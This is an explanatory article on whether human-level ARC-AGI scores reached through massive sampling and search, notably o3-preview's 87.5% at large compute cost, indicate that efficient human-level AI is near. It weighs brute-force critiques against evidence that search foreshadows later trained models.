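# Whether human-level scores reached through massive sampling and search show that efficient human-level AI is near

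## What massive sampling is and how the dispute began

Massive sampling means having an AI model attempt the same problem hundreds, thousands or even millions of times, then using a further step to choose which answer to submit. In December 2024, a system from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used it to reach human-level scores on a well-known test of reasoning, at a computing cost hundreds of times what a person would charge. Researchers disagree about whether such a score is evidence that efficient human-level AI is near. Some expect a cheap model with the same ability to follow soon. Others think the score mostly shows what a model can do with a large computing budget, and a third group says it depends on how far the cost exceeds what a person would be paid.

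### Samples, search and verifiers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually chooses each token partly at random, so it can give different answers when asked the same question twice. One complete attempt at a problem is called a *sample*.

*Test-time compute*, also known as inference compute, is the computation a model uses while answering a question rather than during training. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) divides the ways of using more of it into parallel scaling, where the model writes many independent answers, sequential scaling, where it breaks the problem into successive steps, and hybrids of the two.

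*Search* is a broader term than sampling and covers any procedure that generates, compares and refines many candidate solutions before giving an answer. Writing 1,000 answers and keeping the best one is a crude search. A refinement loop is a less crude one that takes a candidate solution, gets feedback on what is wrong with it, produces a slightly better one, and repeats. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call this loop the defining theme of 2025. The company Poetiq wrote one for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's score on a hard puzzle test from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31 per task.

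Repeated attempts make a model more likely to solve a problem at least once, even though the model itself doesn't improve. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a certain problem on a single attempt, a rate known as *pass@1*. If it tries 100 times, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 tries, that figure passes 99%.

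*Coverage*, or *pass@k*, applies the same idea to a whole test. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) estimate it in *Large Language Monkeys* by drawing N samples for each problem, counting the C correct ones, and computing the chance that k samples picked at random from the N include a correct one. They average this chance, 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k), over all the problems. If none of a problem's N samples is correct, the estimate for that problem is zero. When they drew 10,000 samples per problem from each of the Pythia models, a family of small models, on a set of programming-contest tasks, every model had zero coverage.

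Even with high coverage, someone still has to find the right answer among the samples. In the one-in-100 example, a user who picks one of the 100 answers at random is back to a 1% success rate. A *verifier* is anything that separates right answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker for formal mathematics, or another model acting as a grader. Brown and colleagues used a test suite when they ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample per issue and 56% with 250. Without such a check, people often take a majority vote among the samples, which works when the right answer is also the most common one. In the one-in-100 example it probably isn't, because a wrong answer only has to appear a few times to win.

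### The puzzles

Both results that started the dispute came from ARC-AGI-1, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle consists of grids of at most 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The solver sees a few examples, typically three, of an input grid and its output grid, works out the rule, and applies it to a new input. In one puzzle, the rule is to draw a line between single blue squares and turn every rectangle the line crosses blue. Each puzzle has its own rule, and none needs language or specialist knowledge.

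*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes four sets of puzzles: 400 easy public training puzzles, 400 harder public evaluation puzzles, 100 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 100 that stay fully private. A solver gets two attempts per test input.

People find the puzzles easy, but their scores depend on who is tested. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private set and together solved every puzzle. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary online workers on the public evaluation set. The workers averaged 60.2% with two attempts and 64.2% with three, spending a little under seven minutes per attempt. About ten people tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it for 98.8% of the puzzles. "Human-level" on ARC-AGI-1 can therefore mean anything from about 60% to 98%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the competition, set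 the bar for its grand prize at 85%.

### GPT-4o writes thousands of programs

In mid-2024 language models did badly on this test. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 9% of the public evaluation puzzles and 5% of the semi-private ones when it had to produce the answer directly. That June, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, instead had GPT-4o write short Python programs that might turn the input grid into the output grid. He showed it each puzzle as both image and text, along with worked examples of how to reason about such puzzles.

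GPT-4o wrote thousands of programs per puzzle, and a computer ran each one on the puzzle's examples to see whether it reproduced the known outputs. GPT-4o then tried to debug the most promising failures, and a majority vote among the programs determined which answers to submit. The examples served as an imperfect verifier, since a program can fit three examples and still get the fourth grid wrong, but checking a program against them takes almost no compute.

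Chollet and colleagues list the result as 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private one. The two scores may come from runs of different sizes, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives 2,048 programs per puzzle for the 43% score, while LeGris and colleagues describe roughly 8,000 code completions for the 42%. The leaderboard's rules capped spending at $10,000 for 500 puzzles, or $20 each.

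GPT-4o learned nothing between scoring 5% and scoring 43%, so it is hard to say which score describes the model. ARC Prize likened the way accuracy rose with more programs to brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a score can no longer be attributed to a method alone, only to a method with a given compute budget.

### The o3-preview test

Half a year later, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize jointly presented much higher scores from o3-preview, a newer type of model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI asked for tests at two settings, 6 samples per puzzle and 1,024. On the 100 semi-private puzzles, o3-preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples and 87.5% with 1,024. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, it scored 82.8% and 91.5%.

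The larger semi-private run used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per puzzle. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, that is about 56,000 tokens per sample, the length of a short novel. The six-sample run used almost the same number of tokens per sample, so the larger run was in effect the smaller one repeated about 170 times.

ARC Prize did not explain how 1,024 samples became the one or two answers that the test accepts. Chollet speculated that o3-preview searches through possible chains of reasoning with a second model judging them, since reasoning in plain language, unlike Greenblatt's programs, cannot be checked by running it on the examples. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), thought this needlessly elaborate. He argued that the token counts fit plain repeated sampling with a majority vote, and that only hearsay supported anything more complex. Lambert's explanation is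 simpler and fits the published numbers, but it is still an inference. On either account, 87.5% is the share of puzzles on which the system both produced a right answer and chose it, so it is not a measure of coverage.

Most of o3-preview's lead over GPT-4o didn't come from massive sampling. With six samples per puzzle, o3-preview scored 75.7%, compared with GPT-4o's 5%, and going from 6 samples to 1,024 added only 11.8 points. ARC Prize insisted that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to 75.7%. Even six samples used a lot of compute, though, at about 335,000 tokens per puzzle.

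Some of that gap may come from training on ARC puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the system on 75% of the public training set, and at the time of the announcement ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. This was legitimate, because the public training puzzles are meant to teach the format and the semi-private puzzles are different, but nobody outside OpenAI could say how many points it added. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) later put the share at 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which taken literally would include evaluation puzzles too. The earlier wording is more specific, and the later one is probably shorthand for it.

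### What it cost

OpenAI has never sold o3-preview, so the model has no list price, and every published cost for it is a token count multiplied by the price of another OpenAI model. The o3 released in April 2025 is a different model that uses less test-time compute. ARC Prize measured it at 41% and 53% on the semi-private puzzles, depending on the setting.

At first ARC Prize gave a cost only for the small runs. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quotes $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles and a note that the large configuration took roughly 172 times the compute. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reports that an early estimate for the large run was about $3,400 per puzzle, and that the estimate jumped in the spring of 2025, when ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model. *ARC-AGI-2*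 (2025), the paper on the test's harder successor, gives a somewhat lower figure. In December 2025 ARC Prize repriced everything again, at the rate for o3-pro.

| Date of estimate | Price assumed | Per puzzle, 6 samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 per million tokens | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 per million tokens | about $200 | up to $30,000 |
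| May 2025 | not stated | $200 | $20,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 per million tokens | $26 | $4,560 |

The six-sample figures in the top two rows, and the $60 and $600 rates, can be calculated from the published token counts and totals. ARC Prize's current table lists $167 per puzzle for the small run on the public set. That figure appears to be left over from March, because 111 million tokens at $80 per million come to about $22 per puzzle.

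A person costs far less. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. LeGris and colleagues paid $10 for a session of five puzzles, solved or not, which is $2 each before a small bonus. At $5 per puzzle, the human-cost ratio (the cost per task divided by what a person would be paid for it) is about 900 for the large run at current prices, though estimates have ranged from about 700 to 6,000. The ratio is about 5 for the six-sample run, which scored 11.8 points lower, so "a thousand times too expensive" describes o3-preview only when it is run at large scale to gain those extra points.

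### Three claims that tend to run together

ARC Prize told readers to expect o3-preview's abilities to become "competitive with human work within a fairly short timeline." This forecast contains more than one claim, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The narrowest claim is that some system will soon reach the same score on the same test for no more than a person would charge, here about $5 a puzzle. A leaderboard that lists costs is enough to settle this. But the claim could come true for uninteresting reasons, for instance because newer models were trained on many ARC-like puzzles. Chollet and colleagues see new forms of benchmark contamination of roughly this kind in frontier models.

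A separate question is whether the score shows real ability, meaning that o3-preview worked out unfamiliar rules, as the puzzles are meant to measure, and did not just stumble on answers through many attempts. A system could have this ability and never become cheaper to run. ARC Prize believed that o3-preview had it and said that the result was not simply brute force.

A broader claim is that human-level AI in general will soon be cheap. Grid puzzles come with worked examples and have one right answer, but much paid work has neither. ARC Prize was enthusiastic but did not make this broader claim. Chollet wrote that o3-preview was not artificial general intelligence, and pointed to the roughly 9% of public puzzles that it failed even at 1,024 samples although people find them straightforward, including the one with the line between blue squares. He also expected it to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2,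 where he thought a smart person would get over 95%.

In the same week, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that "within a few years, this type of intelligence will be effectively free." He may mean only that solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles will cost almost nothing. But if he means whatever abilities people use to solve them, his forecast applies to most of the labour market, and a score on 100 grid puzzles is weak evidence for it.

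## The case that such scores are brute force

Three months before it tested o3-preview, ARC Prize was much more sceptical. It argued that *brute force*, a search that tries very many candidates with little guidance about which are promising, would produce the same kind of rising scores.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. In ARC Prize's tests, it scored 18% on the semi-private puzzles and took 70 hours on the 400 public ones, which GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes. But OpenAI had also published a chart showing that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute. People wondered whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) now required only more compute. ARC Prize thought it required more than that, because searches that use no AI also improve in this way.

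### Searching without AI

Before language models could write usable programs, people tried to solve the ARC puzzles with a simpler kind of search. A programmer listed basic grid operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, and a computer tried sequences of them until one turned every example input into its output. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), the two best entries in the first public competition, in 2020, both worked this way, guided by some rules of thumb. The runner-up's list had 50 operations, so each extra step multiplied the number of possible sequences by 50, from 2,500 for two steps to more than 300 million for five.

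Such a search finds the short solutions quickly and then slows down, and its score keeps rising only if the compute keeps multiplying. ARC Prize pointed out that o1's curve has this form, and so does Greenblatt's when he varies the number of programs GPT-4o writes per puzzle. In his own account for Redwood Research, Greenblatt had likened his method to AlphaCode, which generates millions of attempts at a programming problem and then decides which to submit. He also spent about six days improving the prompts and the way he wrote out the grids, so his score didn't come from compute alone.

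ARC Prize also claimed that brute force "and zero AI" can solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1. This slightly overstates what brute force can do. Chollet and colleagues got a figure of 49% by pooling every entry to the 2020 competition, which drew more than 900 teams. The winning entry scored 20%, and the best single program of this type has reached 40%. Because the pool combines the ideas of everyone who entered, 40% is a fairer figure for what one search program can do.

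Even a score of 40% from search without a language model makes Greenblatt's 43% less impressive. Chollet and colleagues judged that, with comparable compute, search guided by a language model did not yet decisively beat search without one. The programmer who won in 2020 said of his own program, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

Chollet and colleagues estimated that, with Greenblatt's method, GPT-4o would have to write, run and debug about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85% on the benchmark. That is nearly 50,000 times the 2,048 used to score 43%, and they expected 100 puzzles to cost millions of dollars. ARC Prize thought the method's impracticality was enough to rule it out.

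ARC Prize added that people don't solve the puzzles this way. They see a handful of possible rules and check those deliberately. ARC Prize cited no experiment, but its claim fits the timings that LeGris and colleagues recorded, since someone who spends under seven minutes on an attempt can't consciously check thousands of rules. In ARC Prize's view, getting the right answer after 100 guesses doesn't make a system intelligent.

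### What exponential costs suggest

o3-preview passed 85% with 1,024 samples per puzzle. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thought the many people who took this as a sign of very fast progress were misreading the charts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he called exponentially rising costs "the characteristic signature of brute force", since costs often rise like that when someone keeps trying the most basic approach.

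Brown and colleagues had tested repeated sampling with ordinary models, so Ord compared their curves with OpenAI's. Between about 20% and 80%, coverage from repeated sampling rises in much the same straight line as o1's accuracy. OpenAI left the numbers off its compute axis, so nobody outside the company could work out whether o1 needed less compute than repeated sampling to make the same gain.

The o3-preview results are also hard to interpret because OpenAI and ARC Prize never showed o1 and o3-preview at the same cost. In the published chart, o1 scored 32% at best, far below o3-preview. However, the cheaper o3-preview run used more than ten times the compute of the low-compute o1 run, and the expensive one used more than a thousand times as much. The gap therefore reflects a better model, more compute, and o3-preview's training on ARC puzzles, and their effects can't be separated from the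 chart.

Ord argued that evidence of real progress was missing, but he did not conclude that o1 or o3-preview is brute force. He noted that refined methods can have exponential costs too, and that o3-preview's points probably lie on a better trend than o1's. To show real progress, a company could run its old and new models over the same range of costs and plot the results alongside those for plain repetition and for people. Without that comparison, he thought, the jump from o1 to o3-preview should hardly change anyone's view of how fast AI is advancing.

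### Intelligence as efficiency

All this assumes that it matters how a system gets its score. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, built that assumption into a definition. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In rough form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence, and the total is an average over many tasks, with more weight on the ones people value. *Priors* are the relevant things the system knows before it starts, and *experience* is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* measures how far the final test goes beyond what was enough to do well in training. If two systems start with the same knowledge and both reach 80% on a new kind of puzzle, the one that needed 400 examples is more intelligent than the one that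 needed four million.

Chollet wanted to stop developers from "buying" skill by writing their own knowledge into the program or training it on unlimited data. His formula doesn't include computation, which he listed separately, along with time, energy and risk, as a kind of efficiency that others might want to add.

Under the 2019 formula, o3-preview's training on ARC's public puzzles counts against it, but drawing 1,024 samples instead of six does not. So anyone who cites Chollet's definition against massive sampling needs the extended version, which also counts compute. ARC Prize had adopted something like it by 2024, when it called efficiency critical to the definition of AGI and limited the compute that prize-winning entries could use.

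The definition may also rely too heavily on one kind of test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that the benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for a specific class of abstraction puzzle. If so, an ARC score would be a poor guide to general intelligence whether or not it was reached efficiently.

ARC Prize has since begun to score efficiency directly. In its newest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system plays unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. This penalises a system that blindly tries every move. But it doesn't penalise reasoning steps or retries inside the model, so a system can still use any amount of compute before each move.

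In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this test with ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two runs cost $26,000 and $19,000, and that the model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It is hard to call that blind trial and error. ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for doing so was lacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

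### Mitchell's doubts

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had long liked the ARC puzzles because solving them should require no training on such puzzles, only a few examples of each, and preferably not much computation. The day after the o3-preview announcement, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, she called the result "quite amazing" but said it did not meet the condition about computation. She had already posted that solving the puzzles by brute-force compute "defeats the original purpose."

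She then said she thought *heuristic search* was a better name, because a language model doesn't propose chains of reasoning blindly. In a heuristic search, an imperfect but useful guide points to the promising candidates. This correction weakens the "brute force" label but doesn't affect her complaint about the amount of compute.

She worried more about whether o3-preview had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles. She recalled a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned to match pixels to actions without learning the concept of a paddle or a ball.

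Mitchell's group later tested this on newer models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They used 480 simple ARC-style puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. The released version of o3 solved up to 77.1% in a single attempt when it was given the grids as text, against 73.0% for people who saw them as pictures. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

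In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the rarest colours, sorted them by their code numbers and chose the second, which happened to be right.

These were single attempts, so massive sampling can't have caused the shortcuts. A cheap model can take them too, and a fall in price would not remove them. Accuracy can also understate how well models grasp the intended ideas. When the models were given pictures instead of text, o3's accuracy without programming tools fell below 7%, yet a substantial share of the models' rules captured the intended idea.

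### Deep Blue

Sceptics have a precedent in chess. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. IBM's account, *Deep Blue*, credits "brute force computing power". The machine's 32 processors let it evaluate 200 million positions per second. Speed alone had not been enough a year earlier, when Deep Blue lost to Kasparov. According to the magazine article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, it was already evaluating 100 million moves per second, about 33 million times as many as a human player.

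Even for Deep Blue, "brute force" is a loose term. Mitchell also describes its method as heuristic search, since it judged positions by a formula that people had written. Deep Blue had no training and could not use its skill outside chess.

Researchers once expected a machine that played chess well to have the abilities people need to do so. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed these abilities, among them planning, complex perception and several kinds of learning. Chollet argues that general abilities let a person learn chess, but playing well doesn't show that a machine has them, because it can take shortcuts. By his account, Deep Blue's builders learned how to make a chess program, and neither the program nor the knowledge carried over to anything beyond similar board games.

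Chess programs later became so efficient that an ordinary phone can now run one that beats any human player, but this did not bring general intelligence. Deep Blue therefore counts against inferring from one human-level score that efficient human-level AI in general is near. It is consistent with the narrower claim that the same score will come to require less computation, as happened in chess.

Deep Blue is a less clear guide to whether o3-preview has the ability the puzzles are meant to measure. The precedent is a good reason not to infer that ability from the score alone. But Deep Blue's engineers could build the machine around the fixed rules of chess, whereas o3-preview had to find a new rule for itself in each ARC puzzle. OpenAI also reported large gains for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard unpublished mathematics problems, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

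### After the concessions

Chollet gave up the strong version of the argument in December 2024, when he wrote in ARC Prize's report that o3-preview's scores were not just brute force and that more compute would not have got GPT-4 to the same level. Taken literally, this conflicts with an estimate he and his colleagues published at about the same time, that GPT-4o would reach 85% if it generated 100 million programs per puzzle. He presumably meant that no sensible budget would have been enough.

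The token counts support him. Even at one token each, a hundred million programs would take more than the 57 million tokens o3-preview used per puzzle, and a working program is far longer. So o3-preview passed 85% with a small fraction of the text that Greenblatt's method would have needed. Its training on ARC puzzles may explain some of the difference, but a blind search would not have reached that score with so little text.

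Ord made a smaller concession, an "educated guess" that o1 does better than brute force. He reasoned that it would not have taken so long to develop otherwise. That is a weak reason, because companies can spend a long time on things that barely work. He also admitted that OpenAI's published data did little to settle the matter.

By 2026 ARC Prize was crediting o1 and o3 with the first signs of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Its complaint about later models is closer to Chollet's original one, that developers can raise a model's skill by training it on more data. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, and that something like this has probably happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it notes that Google's Gemini 3 used the right ARC colour for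 each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not that it had practised on millions of puzzles. If ARC Prize is right, a cheap high score may be worse evidence of fluid intelligence than an expensive one, since a model with that much practice hardly needs to work anything out.

"Brute force" still describes the last 11.8 points of o3-preview's result, which came from repeating the six-sample procedure. Anyone who counts 87.5% as human-level but not 75.7% is relying on those points. Ord's complaint also still applies to the December 2024 figures, because a comparison at unequal cost can't show how much of the jump from o1 came from a better model. The same score may become cheap to reach, but the score alone doesn't show when.

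## The case that such scores are an early sign

ARC Prize forecast that falling costs would soon make o3-preview's abilities competitive with human work. Chollet expected cost-performance to improve "quite dramatically over the next few months and years" and advised readers to plan for it. He didn't explain why he expected this, but others have argued that if a correct answer turns up among 1,000 samples, the model can already produce it. It then only has to be made more probable, which training does well.

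### From a rare success to a reliable one

Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models such as o1, has a model attempt many problems and makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. An answer that appears once in 1,000 samples needs only about ten doublings of its probability to become nearly certain. If the right answer never appears, the method has no success to reinforce, and someone has to supply the solution. So the hard part is getting a model to produce the right answer even once in 1,000 samples, and massive sampling can show that a model already does.

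In a comment that Willison (2025) quotes, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that a model like o1 is valuable largely because its answers can teach its successor, and less because customers can use it. When o1 reaches a right answer after many wrong steps, OpenAI can remove those steps and train the next model on the rest.

The cost of the search then looks more like an investment. In *o3*, a forum thread about the announcement, one commenter objected that a developer can spread the cost of training over every later use of a model but pays for test-time compute again with each question. Another replied that training on the results of a search spreads the cost of that search in the same way. The reply is right in principle, but it assumes that the training works, which experiments would have to show.

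The first step of the argument also needs some care, because a correct sample may be luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. ARC puzzles are much harder to guess. Even a three-by-three output grid in ten colours has a billion possible fillings, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. A correct ARC sample therefore shows that the model has picked up something about the puzzle, though not always the intended rule. If the model used a shortcut to reach a correct answer, training on that answer would make the shortcut more likely too.

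If Lambert is right that o3-preview used a majority vote, the argument is stronger. The extra puzzles it solved with 1,024 samples would then mostly be ones where the right answer was already among the model's most frequent answers, but by a margin too small to show up reliably in six samples. Training would only have to widen that margin. A commenter in the same thread started from the same assumption and drew a more pessimistic but compatible conclusion, that any single attempt at those puzzles was probably wrong.

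### A gold medal hidden among 10,000 programs

OpenAI has reported a case where a compute-heavy search came before a better model. In 2024 it entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training in programming, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Contestants had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each.

According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs per problem. A procedure that engineers designed for the contest grouped the programs by their outputs on test inputs, ranked them, and chose 50 for each problem. Those programs earned 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Fifty chosen at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI later counted all 10,000, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about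 360, so o1-ioi had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the procedure hadn't selected them.

OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3. It scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from 1,024 samples by taking those with the most reasoning. While reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow, simple program to check the answers of a faster one, which replaced part of the engineers' procedure. The pattern was similar on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, where the engineers' procedure raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2214 and an early version of o3 reached 2724 without it.

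The early-sign view predicts this result, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI doesn't say that it trained o3 on o1-ioi's successful programs, so o3 may have improved for other reasons, such as more reinforcement learning or newer training data (though OpenAI checked that the contest problems were not in that data). o3 also used 1,024 samples per problem, which is still massive sampling. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) later reached gold within the 50-submission limit using models that anyone can download. This shows that the ability had spread beyond OpenAI, but it still took a lot of test-time compute.

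### Trading search for training in a board game

If training can replace search, we should be able to measure how much training replaces a given amount of search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board.

He used AlphaZero, a method that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves, and a search looks ahead from them. The network and search together play better than the network alone, so training the network on their games improves it, which in turn makes the next search better.

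Jones trained about 200 such models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated them by playing them against each other. In training, every model used a search of 64 nodes, which are roughly the positions it examines before a move. For the 9×9 board, he then varied the search from 1 node to 512 and looked for combinations of training and search that played equally well. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the test-time compute needed for the same level of play to about one-fifteenth, until the search was down to a single node.

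The result surprised Jones, who had thought of test-time compute as far smaller than training compute, which it is in absolute terms. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took as much compute as running it about a trillion times, so searching 15 times longer on one question takes very little compute next to training a model with ten times the compute. Jones's explanation was that a search only has to improve the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

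Because of that difference in cost, a developer can use search to preview what a model with ten times the training could do. The developer can pay to run a search on a few hundred questions long before anyone can afford to train that model or offer the same ability to millions of users.

Chollet doubted that o3-preview could learn the way AlphaZero does. He thought it depended on chains of reasoning that people had written and experts had labelled. But OpenAI's paper on competitive programming says that o3's strategies emerged from reinforcement learning. OpenAI is better placed to know, but its paper covers programming, where a computer can check the answers.

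### The exchange in language models

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) looked for similar trade-offs in five techniques, including tree search and repeated sampling. As a rule of thumb, they expected that on most language tasks, a model trained with about a tenth of the compute could match the original by using 10 to 100 times more compute at test time.

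How much training compute sampling can replace depends heavily on how easily someone can check the answers. Two researchers used AlphaCode's published results on programming problems to estimate that sampling can replace a factor of 1,000 in training compute, using a million times more test-time compute, if the system may submit any number of programs. If it may submit only ten, sampling can replace at most a factor of ten, using about 28 times more test-time compute. The researchers had little confidence in the larger estimate, which extends a curve to twice the range of the data behind it. On easier mathematics problems, the gains from more samples levelled off.

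They also expected that, on most tasks, 10 to 100 times more training would cut the test-time compute needed by at least a factor of ten. One way to do this is to train a smaller model on more text than usual. Another is to remove the least important connections from a large model and retrain what remains.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared using extra compute when answering with using it on a larger model. They had a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, either revise its answers repeatedly or search with the help of a second model that graded each step. They compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. Total compute, including training, was the same for both.

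On that accounting, the smaller model's search budget depends on how many questions it will have to answer. If the larger model has M times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and R is the number of tokens written in use divided by the number read in training, the smaller model can multiply its test-time compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R.

With M at 14, this comes to about 258 times for a lightly used model (R = 0.16) and about 16 times for a heavily used one (R = 22). The compute saved on training allows a long search on each question only when the model answers few questions.

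On 500 high-school competition math problems, the smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions, and when it had few questions to answer. On the hardest questions the larger model usually did better, and no search method made much progress. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable". But they kept their models fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer trains on the search results.

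### What reasoning models changed

Later experiments with newer models have produced more dramatic comparisons. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model using search outscored a 405-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 mathematics problems. A seven-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on those problems and on problems from the AIME competition. But the best way to search depended on the model, the grader and the difficulty of the problem. Parameter count is also a poor guide to training compute, because a small recent model may have had far more training for its size than a large older one.

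*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the exchange rate between training and inference compute. He grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best in each group needed to reach 70% on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the others. He describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but his token counts differ by a factor of 14.

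Ruiloba Portilla's 14 is close to Jones's 15, even though his figure comes from science questions and Jones's from a board game. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because Ruiloba Portilla compared models from different developers and dates, which differ in much more than training compute. He also counted tokens, and a token from a smaller model usually takes less compute, so the ratio in compute may be lower.

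He made a cleaner comparison between two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, was trained with nine times the compute of gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points from each additional token. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests. Newer models could also use more tokens before their scores stopped rising, but scores eventually stopped rising in every period he studied.

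### Turning an exchange rate into a date

By Jones's rate, 15 times more search compute is worth about 10 times more training compute, so 100 times more search is worth about 50 times more training (15^1.7 ≈ 100 and 10^1.7 ≈ 50). Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, training compute takes about 2.4 years to grow 50-fold, which gives a rough estimate of how long models would take to match the search's results without the extra search.

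Growth may have slowed since then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which can serve as a slower case for growth in training compute. The two aren't the same, but training compute can't outgrow the supply of computers for long.

| Exchange rate | Training increase that a 100-fold search is worth | Years ahead at 5× growth | Years ahead at 2.6× growth |
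|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 50× | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 53× | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, Hex well below perfect play | 18× | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, programs with ten submissions | 10× (the limit) | 1.4 | 2.4 |

In a forum discussion of reasoning models, one participant said that test-time compute mainly pulls abilities forward by one to two years. The table roughly supports this if training compute grows fivefold a year and the exchange rate is among the less favourable ones. With slower growth, every row gives more than two years. Search then shows what models will be able to do further in advance, but the wait for a model that can do it without search is also longer.

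All these figures assume that developers improve their models only by adding training compute, so better training methods would shorten the wait. Early 2025 was unusual because companies had spent very little on reasoning training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought that raising this spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". A company can multiply a budget that small many times within a year, but only until it is as large as the rest of the training budget.

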